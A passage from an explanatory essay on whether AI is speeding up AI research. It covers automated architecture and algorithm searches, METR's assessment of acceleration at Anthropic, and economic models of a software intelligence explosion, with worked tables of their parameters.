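4. A computer runs and scores the new version. The database keeps versions that are good or unusual, and the loop repeats from step 2.

A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its suggestions make sense far more often than random ones would. In DeepMind's tests on two mathematical tasks, results got clearly worse without the database of earlier versions, and also with only a small language model.

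| Task | What AlphaEvolve found |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to Google's computers | A rule that recovers 0.7% of their total capacity |
| A routine for multiplying matrices in Gemini's training | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| More than 50 open mathematical problems | Matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved it on about 20% |

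Google put the first two gains to use, which shows that they held at full scale. But neither changes how Gemini learns. A faster routine, like a faster chip, has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a July 2025 paper by Yixiu Liu and colleagues in China, describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches directly for new architectures. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains the model and fixes bugs, and a third analyses the results. The agents can consult a library of about 100 papers by human researchers. In 1,773 experiments, the system found 106 versions of linear attention that beat the human designs it started from.

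The best designs raised average benchmark scores by only about one percentage point. Keeping the best of 1,773 designs also means keeping some that scored well by luck. The largest models had only a few hundred million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues found that promising variants can fail to train at 3 billion. Liu and colleagues traced nearly half of the ideas in the 106 designs to the human papers and most of the rest to the system's own experiments. They classed only about 7% as original.

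"AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" reports that the number of winning designs rose in proportion to the computation spent, and calls this a scaling law for discovery. But the count includes any design that passes a fixed bar, so a hundred slight variations on one idea would give the same straight line as a hundred new ideas.

More recent agents can take on a whole research problem. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news digest, describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude spent five days on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers without reducing it to the weaker model's level. On the usual scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The human researchers' method scored 0.23 and the agents' method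 scored 0.97. This is a large gain on a real research problem, but one where a program can score each attempt within hours.

All these systems rely on a quick and reliable score, just as the AI-found proofs relied on Lean. There is no such score for a new large-model architecture. A small experiment takes little compute but can mislead, and the only sure way to find out whether a design works at full scale is to train it at that scale.

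### Twice as fast at Anthropic, no change at DeepMind

The most capable systems work inside AI companies, which publish little about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got an unusually close look at one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation and staffing.

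The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale so that models evaluated on different tests can be compared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

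Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the results for public models alone could also be explained by a sudden improvement in one model, Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

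Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Reasoning training could be one of those factors. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison period begins before Anthropic had a reasoning model, so it includes both slower and faster progress. Some of the later acceleration could be the full effect of reasoning training, a single good idea that people found.

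None of this shows whether Anthropic's AI has discovered new designs. A rise in scores could come from better architectures, cleaner data, more practice problems or quicker debugging, and the evidence that might distinguish these causes is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The redacted material therefore probably contains something worth copying, but that might be a new architecture or a long list of small tricks.

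Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about itself that October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

AI may have contributed even though progress didn't accelerate. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its pace, and AI may be supplying some of it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview only a month later in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress. This might also explain his remark, though a formal assessment is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

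The two companies have different models, so both findings could be right. Both findings are about the overall pace of a company's AI development, and neither identifies a new design.

### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI could speed up the search for still better AI. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even if hardware and human staff stayed fixed. This scenario is called a software intelligence explosion.

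Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from a time when AI can do every research task. At that point, better software has the same effect as more researchers. The outcome depends on one number, *r*, how many times the software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose the first doubling of effort takes six months. The second requires twice as much work, but 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as many effective researchers are now doing it, so it takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long.

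| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for all the doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | No limit |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | About 10.5 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | About 20 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 12 months |

Any value of *r* above 1 counts as an explosion, although real software would run into limits long before the doublings became infinitely short. As the last column shows, an explosion with *r* just above 1 could take a decade, which most people wouldn't call explosive.

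Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, probably faster than research effort has been doubling. They put *r* between 1 and 4. They base this range on efficiency because it is easier to measure, but concede that new abilities may have mattered more.

### Why a million students aren't one Alec Radford

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research group, objects to measuring research with a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that such a measure implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A million students could write a lot of code, but adding another million won't help if none of them can tell which experiment is worth running.

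His model therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output that a unit of computation produces on those tasks. Research needs all of its tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another.

A number called σ sets how far one task can substitute for another. If σ is 0.5, the model's formula for research output becomes fairly simple:

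output = 1 / (α<sup>2</sup> / *X* + (1 − α)<sup>2</sup> / *L*)

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, *X* is the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers, and *L* is the number of people. A company with 100 researchers and no AI has an output of 100.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 396 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 400 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 5,525 |
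| 99% | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | 505,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises output by only 1%, because the AI finishes its half almost instantly and the other half still has to be done by people. With half the tasks left and twice as many people on each, a project takes a quarter of the time, and more AI labour cannot shorten it further.

Greater capability alone can also raise output only so far. If AI labour stays at 10,000, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% less than doubles output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. At 99%, output has reached the combined total of AI and human labour, so only greater efficiency can raise it much further.

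An explosion therefore requires two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

As in the growth equation Ord discusses, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. η is how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology improves, and μ is how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The second condition is new, but the first is the same as the old requirement that λ be larger than β if η is 1.

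### Where 3.45 and 1.07 come from

Nobody can observe λ, η, μ or β directly, but the two returns are ratios of growth rates that researchers have estimated. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.36-fold each year, and AI has become about 2.51 times as efficient each year. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.86 and 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

The other estimate takes more steps, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research is done by AI. Anthropic rated 378 categories of its own work but, as Tadepalli notes, published only totals. He uses METR's time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled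 person.

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of that came from better software. The rest came from more training compute, which doesn't count here because an explosion has to work with fixed hardware.
3. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The human-only share of the work therefore shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the time horizon grows.
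4. Multiplying 1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31 gives a rate of 1.16 a year. With better software alone, the human-only share would fall by 69% a year.
5. Tadepalli takes 0.61 as the value of σ, so the rate required is (1 − 0.61) × 0.86, or 0.34, which is a fall of 28% a year. With unrounded figures, the ratio of the two rates is 3.45.

Both conditions hold on these central estimates, but the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. He combined the uncertainties by drawing the inputs at random 200,000 times.

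| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from earlier years of AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

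The rate of efficiency progress contributes more uncertainty than all the other inputs together. Half of his estimate comes from the falling price of running open models, which implies a rate of 1.17 a year. The other half is the average of three studies of training, with rates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The price data alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the training study with the lowest rate would give about 0.1.

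That lowest figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues. It leaves out the transformer and the better balance between model size and the amount of training text, because the benefit of both grew with computation. If ideas like these produced most of the past progress, the forecast of an explosion depends partly on how often someone finds an idea as important as the transformer, which we can't infer from a growth rate.

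Tadepalli's objection also applies in part to his own model, which still treats better work and more work as interchangeable within a single task. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count it only as more efficient at choosing them. A qualitative improvement in reasoning would most likely bring that kind of judgment, and he acknowledges that his model leaves out explosions driven by it.

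### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Each idea can be found only once. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of text, so nobody can make those gains again. The best-known figures on whether ideas get harder to find come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

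AI assistance also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting from AI if the company's overall progress has doubled. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so better methods must account for all of the extra progress. Methods must now improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds.

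Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers to run their experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, gives a range of 4 to 9 to allow for the uncertainty. She raises the figure to about 10 because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

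She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. She writes that if such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

That extrapolation assumes no other input gets in the way, and experiments are the obvious candidate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published in November, Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computers for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

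progress in methods ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If both inputs became 2.5 times as large, progress would also become 2.5 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 2.5<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.66, times as fast, so AI labour would be directly responsible for about 44% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, instead of METR's 80%. AI is also partly responsible for the rest if it was the reason for buying the computers, but a software intelligence explosion couldn't rely on buying more.

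How far labour can replace compute in AI research is an open question. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated that labour could easily replace compute when they counted all research compute, but not at all when they counted only experiments as large as the leading models.

Eth and Davidson reply that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. This works well for ideas that show their value in small models, but badly for ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. ASI-Arch's whole search took about 20,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used more than 100 times as many to train the base model for R1, and testing a single idea at that scale would take about as many as that training run.

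Better judgment could reduce the need for large tests. A researcher who understood why designs succeed at large scale would need fewer of them, just as the planner in the first section could look further ahead by ignoring most of its options. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further. If that is right, the company may have found a way to learn a lot from small experiments, but it also redacted that part of the analysis.

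### Answers to the four questions

ASI-Arch's best designs did better than the human-designed ones after training on the same text, so ability rose a little with knowledge held fixed. AlphaEvolve made Gemini cheaper to train but didn't improve its reasoning. At Anthropic, training compute doesn't explain the faster progress, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that progress came from better data.

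Published searches have mostly found improvements of about a percentage point, though Primer may be an exception. But if METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic gained about an extra year of progress in a year. Much of the evidence for this gain comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be smaller in other work.

Some of the discoveries are very simple, such as squaring the output of one formula. Others, such as the networks from the early architecture searches, have complicated connections that no person would have designed. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which kind its models have been finding.

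These searches needed thousands of attempts but little human time per attempt, so they make improvements much easier to find when a small, quick test can detect them. No published search has found a change as important as the transformer. But a company that found one in 2026 would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that none has been found than it would have been in 2017, when Google published the transformer.
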